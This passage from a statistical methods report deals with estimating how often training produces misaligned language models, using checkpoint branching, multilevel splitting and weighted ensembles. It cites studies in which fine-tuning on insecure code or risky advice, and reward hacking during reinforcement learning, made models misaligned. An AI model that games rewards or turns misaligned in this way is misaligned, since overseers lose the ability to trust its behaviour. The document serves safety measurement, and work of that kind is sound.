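The developer has 200 independent observations in the first row but only 20 in the last, where repeat runs of the same model add no information. A developer who assumes the first case when the last is true reports a bound about nine times too low. The developer cannot tell from the clean runs which row is right, because they contain no failures to check for clustering.

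Pooling also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. The two models that were misaligned on both seeds each had more than 200 billion parameters, so clean runs of much smaller models may be poor evidence about a larger one. In the fit above, partial pooling lowers the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest differences, from 100% to 69%, mainly because of clean runs from smaller models.

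### Why provoked failures do not estimate p

Seven of Schreiber and Goldstein's 23 runs were misaligned, or 30%, but this does not mean that ordinary training produces a misaligned model 30% of the time. The researchers chose data already known to cause misalignment. Their result bears on the probability of misalignment given such data, which is only one part of p:

p = t × m + (1 − t) × r.

Here t is the chance that an ordinary run contains a comparable trigger, m is the chance of misalignment in a run with such a trigger, and r is the chance in a run without one. If m is 30%, triggered runs contribute 0.3 percentage points to p when t is 1% and 3 percentage points when t is 10%. The experiments measure neither t nor r. Even a very low m would not guarantee a small p, because ordinary training might cause misalignment in some other way.

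The value of m for a given model also depends on the fine-tuning data. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all twelve models became misaligned, most of them within the first few steps. Some of this increase is due to the test, which includes questions about human safety that overlap with the medical advice.

The length of the training answers can affect whether fine-tuning makes a model misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after only 40 safe examples, and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, which looked like lasting protection. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second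 round did make the model misaligned.

Researchers who want to study a failure also adjust their experiments until it occurs. Golechha and colleagues switched to harder coding problems, removed those that a stronger model could easily solve, and encouraged more exploration so that the document-trained models would discover the hacks. They also did not mix ordinary text into the synthetic documents. These are sensible ways to create misaligned models for study, but each raises the failure rate by design. Published rates may be further inflated if experiments that produce no misalignment are less likely to be published.

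The control runs are closer to ordinary training, but they do not provide an estimate of r either. Schreiber and Goldstein's rule uses the secure-code runs as the baseline, so none of them can count as misaligned, however badly the model behaves. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that this may hide harm from the secure-code training. To estimate r, researchers would have to judge the controls by a fixed criterion and train many more of them. If r were 1%, there would be a 79% chance that all of 23 control runs were clean.

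## Branching several runs from one checkpoint

Most of the fine-tuning experiments repeated only the last and cheapest part of training, because the seeds for each model started from the same pretrained weights. A developer could do the same at full scale by training a few models partway, saving a checkpoint of each, and continuing every checkpoint several times with new random seeds. Each continuation is called a branch. Ten branches from one checkpoint can cost far less than ten full runs, but anything that went wrong before the checkpoint affects all ten.

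### Variance between and within checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains k models to a checkpoint and continues each one m times, which produces km final models. Each branch gets a new seed for whatever is still random after the checkpoint, such as the order of the remaining data or the outputs the model samples during reinforcement learning. Let q be the chance that a branch from a particular checkpoint is misaligned. This chance may differ between checkpoints, and p is its average over all the checkpoints the procedure could produce.

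If a misaligned outcome counts as 1 and a clean one as 0, the variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p). This divides exactly into variation between checkpoints and variation within them:

p(1 − p) = (variance of q) + (average of q(1 − q)).

The correlation between branches, ρ, is the share that lies between checkpoints:

ρ = (variance of q) / (p(1 − p)).

The table shows three ways in which p could be 1%.

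| Where misalignment comes from | ρ | Chance that a second branch is misaligned if the first is |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint has q = 1% | 0 | 1% |
| One checkpoint in ten has q = 10%, the rest zero | 0.09 | 10% |
| One checkpoint in a hundred has q = 100%, the rest zero | 1 | 100% |

The last column equals p + ρ(1 − p). When misalignment is rare, ρ is therefore roughly the chance that if one branch from a checkpoint is misaligned, another branch from that checkpoint is too.

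Write V for the variance of a single outcome. Averaging m branches from one checkpoint shrinks the within-checkpoint variance to (1 − ρ)V/m but leaves the between-checkpoint variance at ρV. Averaging over k checkpoints then divides both by k, so the estimate of p has variance

(V/k) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) = V × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (km).

An estimate from n independent runs has variance V/n. The two are equal when n is

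km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

and this is the effective number of runs. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people in each household or village, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

With a single checkpoint, the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, ten branches are equivalent to 5.3 independent runs and a hundred to 9.2, and the limit is ten. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is two.

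### Dividing a budget

More branches per checkpoint leave less money for checkpoints. Let c be the cost of training to a checkpoint and b the cost of one branch, so that the whole design costs k(c + mb). For a fixed budget, the best design has the smallest product of cost and variance. Multiplying the two formulas, k cancels and the product is V times

cρ + b(1 − ρ) + mbρ + c(1 − ρ)/m.

Only mbρ and c(1 − ρ)/m depend on m. One rises with m and the other falls, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

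m = √((c/b) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Branches are most useful when they are cheap compared with checkpoints and when ρ is low.

Suppose a checkpoint costs 20 units, a branch costs 1, and the budget is 100. A full run costs 21, so the budget covers four. If ρ is 0.1, the formula gives m = √(20 × 9), or about 13. Three checkpoints with 13 branches each cost 99 units and are equivalent to 39/2.2, or about 18, independent runs. If ρ is 0.5, the best m is about 4.5. Four checkpoints with 4 branches each cost 96 units and are equivalent to 6.4 independent runs. Adding a fifth branch to each checkpoint uses up the budget and raises this to 6.7.

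| Design | Final models | Effective runs if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 full runs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 checkpoints × 5 branches | 20 | 14.3 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 × 13 | 39 | 17.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 × 30 | 60 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 × 80 | 80 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Designs with fewer checkpoints are risky for a developer who doesn't know ρ. Three checkpoints with 13 branches are the best choice in the table if ρ is 0.1, but worse than four full runs if ρ is 0.9. Four checkpoints with five branches each are never worse than four full runs, because the extra branches are paid for with money that would otherwise be left over.

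### Why clean branches may add nothing

The effective number of runs measures how precisely a design estimates p. But a developer who expects to see no misalignment needs an upper bound on p, and the gain from branching may not carry over to that bound. Suppose one checkpoint in a thousand always leads to a misaligned model and the others never do. Then ρ is 1, and one clean branch guarantees that every other branch from that checkpoint is clean, so only the number of checkpoints affects the bound. Three checkpoints with 13 clean branches each give a 95% upper bound of 63%, the same as three clean full runs. Four clean full runs give 53%.

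| Design, with every branch clean | 95% upper bound on p if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 full runs | 53% | 53% |
| 4 checkpoints × 5 branches | 14% | 53% |
| 3 × 13 | 7.4% | 63% |
| 2 × 30 | 4.9% | 78% |
| 1 × 80 | 3.7% | 95% |

If the developer knew that ρ was 0.1, the 39 clean branches would give a bound of about 16%, even if misalignment were spread among checkpoints in the least favourable way. That is close to the 15% bound from 18 independent clean runs. But the developer cannot estimate ρ from clean runs, just as they could not tell from clean runs pooled across several models how much p varied between them.

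Measuring ρ for a benchmark score instead doesn't solve the problem, because the spread of ordinary runs is weak evidence about rare bad ones. In the example where one checkpoint in a thousand is bad, three checkpoints would all be good 99.7% of the time.

Developers can learn about ρ from misaligned branches. If one branch turns out misaligned, the developer can run twelve more from the same checkpoint. If at least eleven of those are misaligned, that would suggest that the cause lies before the checkpoint, while one or none would suggest that it lies mostly after. (Multilevel splitting also adds runs where trouble appears, by copying the branches closest to failure.) Full-scale training will usually produce no misaligned branch to follow up. Researchers could collect enough of them in small models, but would then have to argue that ρ is similar in large ones.

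A developer doesn't need ρ if it already has a finished pretrained model and wants to know how likely the next post-training run on that model is to go wrong. The checkpoint is then part of the recipe, so the developer is estimating q for that checkpoint, and the branches are independent trials. Eighty clean branches give an upper bound on q of 3.7%, but this bound doesn't apply to the developer's next pretrained model.

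### When the outcome becomes fixed

The best time to branch depends on when in training random variation determines the outcome. If this happens early, branches from a late checkpoint are nearly copies of each other, with ρ close to 1. Researchers have studied this timing mainly in image classifiers.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network to a chosen step, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They blended the two final sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each blend. A rise in error between the two networks is called a barrier, and networks with no barrier between them lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low error.

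Copies made at the start of training ended up in different basins for every network except the smallest. For the larger networks, blends of these copies did no better than random guessing. Copies made after an early point in training ended up in the same basin.

| Network | Images | Point after which copies share a basin |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
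| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies made later also have less training left to drift apart, and that alone might explain the trend. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every copy for the full length after the split, and the results were the same.

Two copies that share a basin can still behave differently. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Frankle and colleagues also counted the images that the two copies classified differently. The count stayed roughly the same however late they made the copies, except that it fell for the latest copies of two variants. It had no visible relationship to the barriers. A developer who inferred from a vanishing barrier that ρ had reached 1 could therefore be badly wrong.

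A related experiment found more of a link. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a "parent" classifier and started "children" from it at different points in its training. Barriers between the children disappeared when they branched off after the first two or three of the parent's 200 passes through the data. The researchers also measured how often two children disagreed on test images, scaled so that 1 meant unrelated errors. Children that branched off later disagreed less, and they disagreed less than two independently trained networks did, but some disagreement remained even within a basin. By this measure, ρ rises with the age of the checkpoint but stays below 1.

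Runs branched at step zero share only their initial weights, which seems to have little effect on how much their final losses vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter language model five times under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs per condition are too few to rank these figures. They are consistent with nearly independent outcomes among runs that share initial weights, but branching this early saves no compute.

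### The Butterfly Effect

Ordinary branches differ at every step after the checkpoint, so it's hard to tell how sensitive training is at any one moment. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated single moments by training a network to a chosen time, copying it, and adding a small amount of noise to the weights of one copy. Both copies then continued training on the same data in the same order, on hardware set to give repeatable results. Without the added noise, the two final networks were identical, so any difference had to come from the noise.

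In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the effect depended strongly on timing:

- At the start of training, noise of about 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights produced large barriers. Changing a single weight was enough, even though the change was smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware.
- After 0.5% of training, the same disturbances produced much smaller barriers.
- After half of training, only noise of about 10% of the initial scale produced any barrier.

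Increasing the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable, as did using a wider network with fewer layers. Combining both changes did not remove the sensitivity at the very beginning.

Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order, which would produce a barrier without any difference in behaviour. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the neurons to align the networks, but this did not lower the barriers. The networks' internal representations of the same images also differed. The researchers conclude that the disturbances probably led to real differences in what the networks learned.

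Their fine-tuning results are closer to the case of a developer who branches from a pretrained model. For image classifiers, more pretraining made fine-tuning more stable, and barriers after the longest pretraining were close to zero for all but the largest disturbances. Language models did not follow this pattern consistently. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a small language model with public checkpoints, from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, both of which involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another, the barriers were largest for the most heavily pretrained checkpoint. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model fine-tuned on maths problems, longer pretraining also reduced stability in some cases. The researchers suggest that a heavily pretrained model may fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle, but they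 did not test this.

Branching from a later checkpoint therefore does not always make the outcome depend less on chance, though each comparison rests on only two or three repetitions. The experiments compared weights, losses, internal representations and image labels, but did not measure alignment. Sharing a basin may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two models to respond alike to a rare chance to deceive someone.

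### Language models branched during pretraining

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) come closest to giving a curve for ρ in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained small byte-level language models for 200 bytes per parameter and branched them after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per parameter. The branches from each checkpoint saw the same remaining data in different orders. The researchers then compared how much the branches' predictions disagreed with how much those of fully independent runs did.

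Their measure, called spread, is the average divergence between each model's predictions and the pooled predictions of the group. It behaves much like a variance. The share of spread that branches lose, compared with independent runs, is therefore a reasonable stand-in for ρ, at least for next-byte predictions. If f is the fraction of training completed before the branch, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found

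share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × f^0.445.

Branching after 10% of training loses about 31% of the spread, and branching halfway loses about 63%. Branching at 90% would lose about 82%, but this figure is extrapolated well beyond the latest branch point tested, at 62.5%.

If ρ for misalignment followed this curve, branching would rarely be worthwhile. If cost is proportional to training steps, two branches from one checkpoint cost as much as 2 − f full runs and provide as much information as 2/(1 + ρ) independent runs.

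| Branch point | ρ from the curve | Cost of two branches, in full runs | Worth, in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of training | 0.31 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The developer loses by branching early or halfway and breaks even by branching at 90%. Using more than two branches per checkpoint would make the early and halfway losses larger. In the earlier example, where the checkpoint comes after 95% of the cost, ρ would be about 0.84, and the full budget of 100 units would give the equivalent of 4.6 independent runs rather than 18.

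This calculation applies a curve for ordinary predictions in small models to a rare behaviour in large ones, so its numbers are not a forecast. It does show that even a low-cost branch is worthwhile only if training after the checkpoint contributes a clearly larger share of the variance than of the cost.

Post-training might do so. It takes little compute compared with pretraining, and reward hacking, for example, arises during reinforcement learning. The spread between branches also depends on the type of fine-tuning. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used LoRA after the checkpoint, the spread was a quarter to a half of what they got when they updated every weight. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, so their two seeds per model may understate how much results would vary under full fine-tuning.

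### When pretraining decides the result of fine-tuning

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) ran a version of the branching design across pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their initial weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities from a single group, either the Americas or the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two.

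The models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. To compare the two sources of chance, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with a different data order every time. Each of the best and worst models gave similar results across its 14 branches, and only the models near the boundary between success and failure varied much.

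Of the 278 models, 216 did no better on the mixed test than expected by chance, 15 clearly succeeded and 47 fell in between. Suppose that branches from the 15 always succeed, branches from the 216 never do, and branches from the other 47 succeed half the time. The probability of success is then 14% and ρ is about 0.65, even though one checkpoint in six has branches that are as likely to fail as to succeed. Fine-tuning a single one of these models any number of times would give a developer at most as much information as 1.5 independent runs.

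The developer could not have picked the good checkpoints by their pretraining loss. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were in the successful group of 15, about as many as a random choice would give. Accuracy on familiar questions would not have helped much either, since most models learned the fine-tuning task well whether or not they could handle the mixed test.

This task was artificial and tested an ability. Yang and Park did see differences between pretraining seeds in real language models. They fine-tuned the ten public Pythia runs at each of two sizes on invented facts about people, cities and countries, then tested whether the models could combine two facts learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests also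 depends partly on its pretraining run. Together, these results are a reason not to assume that ρ is small just because misalignment first becomes visible in post-training.

### Reporting branches as branches

Researchers often use branches to estimate how much their results would vary if they trained again. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports single runs because training is expensive, but gives one such estimate for reference. The estimate comes from training a 1.6-billion-parameter model to 90% completion, then running the last 10% three times on separate sets of data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points across the three branches.

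That figure covers only variation that arises in the last tenth of training. If benchmark scores followed the curve for spread, the three branches would show about 18% of the variance between independent runs. The standard deviation between independent runs would then be about 0.24 points, more than twice as large, though the true factor could be quite different.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) label such results correctly in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*. They trained a language model in three stages to judge whether it could answer a question, and scored its judgement on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four independent runs of the first two stages averaged 0.777, with a standard deviation of 0.009. They then ran the third stage with three seeds, all starting from one of the resulting models. These runs averaged 0.811, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They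 report the two sets separately and state that the third-stage figures "do not quantify full-pipeline seed variation".

If differences between the models after two stages carried over fully into the third, the standard deviation for the whole procedure would be √(0.009² + 0.003²), or about 0.0095, which is about three times the figure from the branches, and ρ would be about 0.9. Both standard deviations are rough because they come from only three and four runs, and the third stage might shrink or enlarge the earlier differences.

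*Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026), which trains models on genetic data, also reports the two kinds of repetition separately. One table shows the variation across three fine-tuning seeds from a single pretrained checkpoint, and another shows the variation across three independent pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once.

The equivalent for misalignment is to report both the number of checkpoints and the number of branches from each. A reader told only that 39 runs showed no misalignment might infer an upper bound of 7.4%. But if those runs were 13 branches from each of three checkpoints, and there is no evidence about ρ, the bound could be as high as 63%.

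## Multilevel splitting of training runs

The branching designs above give every checkpoint the same number of branches, even if most checkpoints are very unlikely to lead to a misaligned model. Multilevel splitting creates more branches from the checkpoints that seem most likely to lead to one. Partway through training, the developer stops the runs that show no warning signs, makes several copies of the rest, and corrects for the copying when estimating p. Under good conditions, the compute of 100 full runs can give as precise an estimate as several thousand full runs.

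The method comes from nuclear shielding, where physicists needed to know how many particles would get through a barrier that stops nearly all of them. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who credited the idea to von Neumann. Other fields have since reinvented it many times. Telecommunications engineers developed a variant called RESTART to estimate how often networks lose data packets, and civil engineers developed a closely related method, subset simulation, for tall buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes.

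### The procedure

The developer first needs a score, a number that tends to rise on the way to misalignment and that the developer can measure at any checkpoint. One candidate is the share of training tasks on which the model hacks its reward. The developer then chooses levels, such as a hacking rate of 5% after a third of training and 20% after two thirds. If every misaligned run passes both levels,

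p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃,

where p₁ is the chance that a run reaches the first level, p₂ is the chance that a run at the first level goes on to reach the second, and p₃ is the chance that a run at the second level ends up misaligned. Each factor is much larger than p, so estimating it takes far fewer trials. For training runs, the steps would be:

1. Start N runs with independent seeds and train each for a third of its length.
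2. Stop the runs below the first level. Make R₁ copies of each remaining checkpoint and give every copy a new seed.
3. Train the copies for another third, stop those below the second level, and make R₂ copies of each of the rest, again with new seeds.
4. Train these copies to the end and count the misaligned models, M.

The estimate of p is M / (N × R₁ × R₂). Suppose 12 of 100 runs reach the first level and the developer makes ten copies of each. If 9 of the 120 copies reach the second level and 11 of the 90 copies made from those 9 end up misaligned, the estimate is 11/10,000, or 0.0011. Multiplying the three observed fractions gives the same answer.

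*Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) shows that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is p. If the developer had also copied the stopped runs, and all their copies had failed, each of the 100 starting runs would have 100 descendants, or 10,000 in all. Because every copy gets fresh random choices, the path from the start to any one descendant has the same distribution as an ordinary training run. Each descendant is therefore misaligned with probability p, and the average number of misaligned descendants is 10,000p. Descendants of the same run tend to be alike, which makes the estimate more variable but does not change its average.

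The fresh randomness must come from sources the training procedure already uses. A copy keeps the checkpoint's weights and the optimizer's record of recent updates, but gets a new order for the remaining data and new samples during reinforcement learning. Copies with the same random choices would end up identical, as Kwok and colleagues' undisturbed copies did. Adding noise to the weights would separate them, but it would also change the procedure whose p the developer wants to know. *GANISP* (2021) notes that copies of a random system separate without such noise. It also mentions a simulation of fluid flowing past an obstacle in which random disturbances failed to produce varied rare events.

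The argument also depends on every misaligned run passing every level, because the procedure estimates the probability that a run passes all the levels and then ends up misaligned. If the score were independent of misalignment and a tenth of runs passed each of the two levels, the estimate would average p/100 instead of p.

### How many copies to make

The procedure above is called fixed splitting, because the developer sets the number of copies in advance. The amount of training it requires is hard to predict. Suppose the developer starts with 100 runs and makes ten copies of each checkpoint. If a tenth of the segments (thirds of a run) pass each level, the developer trains about 100 segments at each stage. If a fifth pass, the number of segments doubles at each stage, and the total training rises from the equivalent of 100 full runs to 233. If a twentieth pass, only about 25 segments remain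 for the last stage.

Fixed effort splitting avoids this by training the same number of segments at every stage. The developer picks each segment's starting checkpoint at random from those that reached the level, and may pick the same one more than once. The estimate is the product of the fractions of segments that pass each stage. Hodgson and colleagues note that this estimate is still unbiased, though its variance is harder to analyse.

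With adaptive levels, the developer doesn't have to set the levels in advance, but ranks the runs by score and places each level so that a chosen share of them pass. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, prove that a correct version of this method gives an unbiased estimate for any number of runs and any score, provided that every failure lies above the final level. In one test, where the true probability was about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a version that mishandled tied scores gave an estimate almost 100 times too low. Ties would be common among training runs, because most runs would score zero on an evaluation that counts misaligned answers.

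Subset simulation also uses adaptive levels, and *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) reports that letting a tenth of the samples pass each level is close to optimal. One version copies trajectories from the moment they cross a level. The standard version makes small random changes to all the inputs of a successful simulation and keeps the result if it still passes the level. In training, each change would mean restarting the run from the beginning. By Beck and Zuev's formula, the standard version is about 800 times as efficient as direct counting when the probability is one in a million, but only about three times when it is one in a thousand.

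### A probability of 1 in 1,000

Suppose that p is 0.001 and that there are three levels, the last of which is misalignment itself. Each level takes a third of a run and has a probability of 0.1 of being reached from the one before. Training 100 segments per level then takes as much compute as 100 full runs. Direct counting with 100 full runs has a relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p) of √(0.999/(100 × 0.001)), or 316%.

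For splitting, suppose also that all checkpoints at a level have the same chance of reaching the next one. Each level then adds (1 − 0.1)/(100 × 0.1), or 0.09, to the squared relative error. The total over three levels is 0.27, which gives a relative error of √0.27, or 52%. Fixed effort splitting does slightly worse, at 54%. Direct counting would need 3,700 full runs to reach 52%.

The gain depends on the number of levels. Bréhier (2015) explains in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* that, for a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when they all have the same probability. The designs in the table use equally probable levels and divide each run into equal segments, so each design requires the equivalent of 100 full runs with 100 segments per level, or ten full runs with ten segments per level.

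| Levels | Chance of passing each | Relative error with 100 segments per level | Chance of an estimate above zero with 10 segments per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct counting) | 0.1% | 316% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 78% | 8% |
| 3 | 10% | 52% | 28% |
| 6 | 32% | 36% | 87% |
| 10 | 50% | 32% | 99% |

The relative error never falls below 26%, no matter how many levels are used. Each extra level also requires the score to be informative at another point in training, and early in training there may be little to measure.

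With three levels and ten segments per level, the estimate is zero 72% of the time, so a zero estimate provides little information about p. When the estimate is above zero, it averages 0.0036, more than three times the true value.

An attempt that fails to reach the last level can still give an upper bound. Suppose that one of ten segments passes the first level, one of the next ten passes the second, and none of the last ten ends up misaligned. Bounding each of the three probabilities at 98.3% confidence and multiplying the bounds gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 7.5%, compared with 26% after ten clean full runs. However, all ten of the last segments start from the same checkpoint, so the bound holds only if that checkpoint is no safer than others that reach the second level.

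The example also assumes that a run below the first level after a third of training will never become misaligned. If some runs reach the level later, the developer has to train all the runs below it to the end to find out which ones do. With 100 segments per level, this raises the compute needed from 100 full runs to about 190, which is still far below 3,700.

### Choosing a score

The ideal score is q, the chance that a branch from the checkpoint will be misaligned, which physicists call the committor. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that adaptive splitting matched its theoretical behaviour when the score was the committor but departed significantly from it with other scores. Estimating q would require running many branches from each checkpoint, which splitting is meant to avoid, so a developer has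 to use a substitute score.

The reward-hacking rate takes little extra compute to measure, because reinforcement learning already produces attempts at the tasks. It also rose along with misalignment in Jose and Stastny's runs. But once the model hacks most tasks in every run, the rate no longer distinguishes the runs that will become misaligned from the rest.

Regular misalignment tests are more direct, but their results may not change until it is too late to make useful copies of the run. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment mostly appeared after the models had learned the task. They had no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they tried fine-tuning it on successive pieces of the dataset, but small pieces produced no measurable change and large ones skipped the transition. A continuous measure, such as the probability that a model gives to prepared misaligned answers,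 might rise sooner. A developer would first have to check on small models that the measure predicts how a run ends.

In *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) had some success using forecasts as the score. They used a fast AI imitation of a climate model to predict extreme events weeks ahead. A developer could similarly train a predictor on hundreds of small training runs. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict the final performance of a PolyPythia run until late in training.

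### Misalignment that arrives suddenly

Splitting works poorly when the score rises too late, as in simulations of heavy rain. If the score is the rainfall, researchers copy a simulation only when rain picks up, and the copies have no time to diverge before the storm peaks. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (2024) solves this in a simple model of the atmosphere by making the copies a set time before the event. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) found that a similar rule, based on how quickly copies diverge, also worked in a more complex model. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (2025) examines the trade-off in timing, since copies made too late barely differ and those made too early return to ordinary weather.

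A developer who saves checkpoints could restart training from an earlier one in the same way, but it's unclear how far back to go. Misalignment appeared at very different points in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs. If it followed Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' curve, copies made late in training would vary much less than independent runs.

### Outcomes decided before the first level

Splitting does not help if random events before the first copies are made have already determined each run's outcome, because all the descendants of a starting run then end the same way. In the example with three levels, the estimate becomes the share of the 100 starting runs that were bound to fail, and its relative error returns to 316%.

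Smaller differences between checkpoints do much less harm. Lagnoux and Lezaud derive an extra variance term for the case where some checkpoints at a level are more likely to lead to failure than others. Suppose half the checkpoints at the first level never reach the second, and the other half reach it a fifth of the time. The extra term then raises the relative error only from 52% to 60%.

A small number of distinct starting runs behind the final models is a warning sign. In one test by Bréhier and colleagues, all 20 final trajectories came from two starting ones. Eleven misaligned models descended from two starting runs would be much weaker evidence than eleven from independent runs. Most of Yang and Park's pretrained models gave consistent results however often they were fine-tuned, which suggests that the final models could descend from just a few starting runs if the first level came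 after pretraining.

### A second route to misalignment

A score based on reward hacking may miss misalignment that has another cause. Bréhier and colleagues show how misleading the results can be when a rare event can happen by two routes. They simulated a particle moving randomly between two valleys connected by an upper and a lower channel. They compared several scores, using 100 trajectories at a time and repeating the procedure two million times in one setting.

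When the score was the distance from the starting valley, the estimates used the two channels about equally often. The upper channel accounted for about 70% of the total probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. When the score was the horizontal position, 98% of the non-zero estimates used only the lower channel and averaged 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a third of the true value. Fewer than one in 1,000 used only the upper channel, but these averaged more than 1,000 times the true value, which brought the overall average back up.

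The method was unbiased with either score, but repeating it only a few times with the second score would almost certainly give an estimate that was too low. The estimates would also agree with each other, so the error would be hard to notice. Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the method with several scores until their confidence intervals overlap. In a harder setting, even six million repetitions were not enough.

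Training runs that become misaligned without ever raising the score are a worse problem, because the developer stops them and never counts them, however many times the procedure is repeated. Letting all the stopped runs finish would give only a loose bound on how often this happens. Even if none of the 100 starting runs became misaligned without passing the first level, the 95% upper bound on the probability of doing so would be 3%, 30 times the p in the example.

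A correction that needs less compute is to finish a random tenth of the stopped runs and give each one ten times its usual weight. In the example, this adds about as much compute as nine full runs. The estimate is then correct on average, but if the second route has a probability of 0.001, the developer has only about a 1% chance of seeing it in a single study. When it does appear, one misaligned run will usually add 0.1 to the estimate, which is 100 times the route's true probability.

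### Weighted ensembles of responses

Weighted ensemble sampling builds in this correction by keeping some low-scoring trajectories at every stage. Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other. In October 2026, Liu, Didier and colleagues applied it to the responses of finished language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

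This method starts many responses to one prompt and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At set points in the text, it sorts the unfinished responses into groups by score and continues about the same number from each group. Within a group, it chooses which responses to copy at random, in proportion to weight, and divides the group's total weight equally among the copies. Rare but promising beginnings therefore get about as many copies as common, harmless ones, but each copy has less weight. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that meet the criterion. It is unbiased for any score because each group keeps its total weight when its responses are copied.

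The first task was to estimate how often TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, produces a toxic one. For one prompt, about a million ordinary samples gave a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the results with 14,336 samples per estimate. The last column compares the method's efficiency with that of ordinary sampling using the same number of samples.

| Score used to group responses | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Estimates equal to zero | Efficiency |
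|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of the text so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Model's internal activity, then toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Splitting on toxicity alone did worse than ordinary sampling, because the opening words of a story give little indication of how it will end. Liu and colleagues got better results by grouping responses first by the model's internal activity and later by toxicity. The reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%, and small differences between the average estimates mean little.

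Even the best score only doubled the efficiency. Ordinary sampling with 14,336 responses would give a zero estimate about 84% of the time, compared with 2.9% here. The standard deviation of the estimates is still larger than their average, so a few large estimates must be offsetting many that are too low. A non-zero estimate is therefore not a reliable sign that splitting has worked.

The second task used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For disinformation requests to Llama, the combined score gave an average estimate of 2.23%, against a reference of 2.59%. Its standard deviation over five seeds was 0.52 percentage points, while the formula for ordinary sampling gives 0.50. For requests about illegal goods, where the reference was 0.25%, the standard deviation was 0.07 points, compared with 0.16 for ordinary sampling. The combined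 score therefore had a lower standard deviation than ordinary sampling for the rarer behaviour, though five seeds give only a rough comparison.

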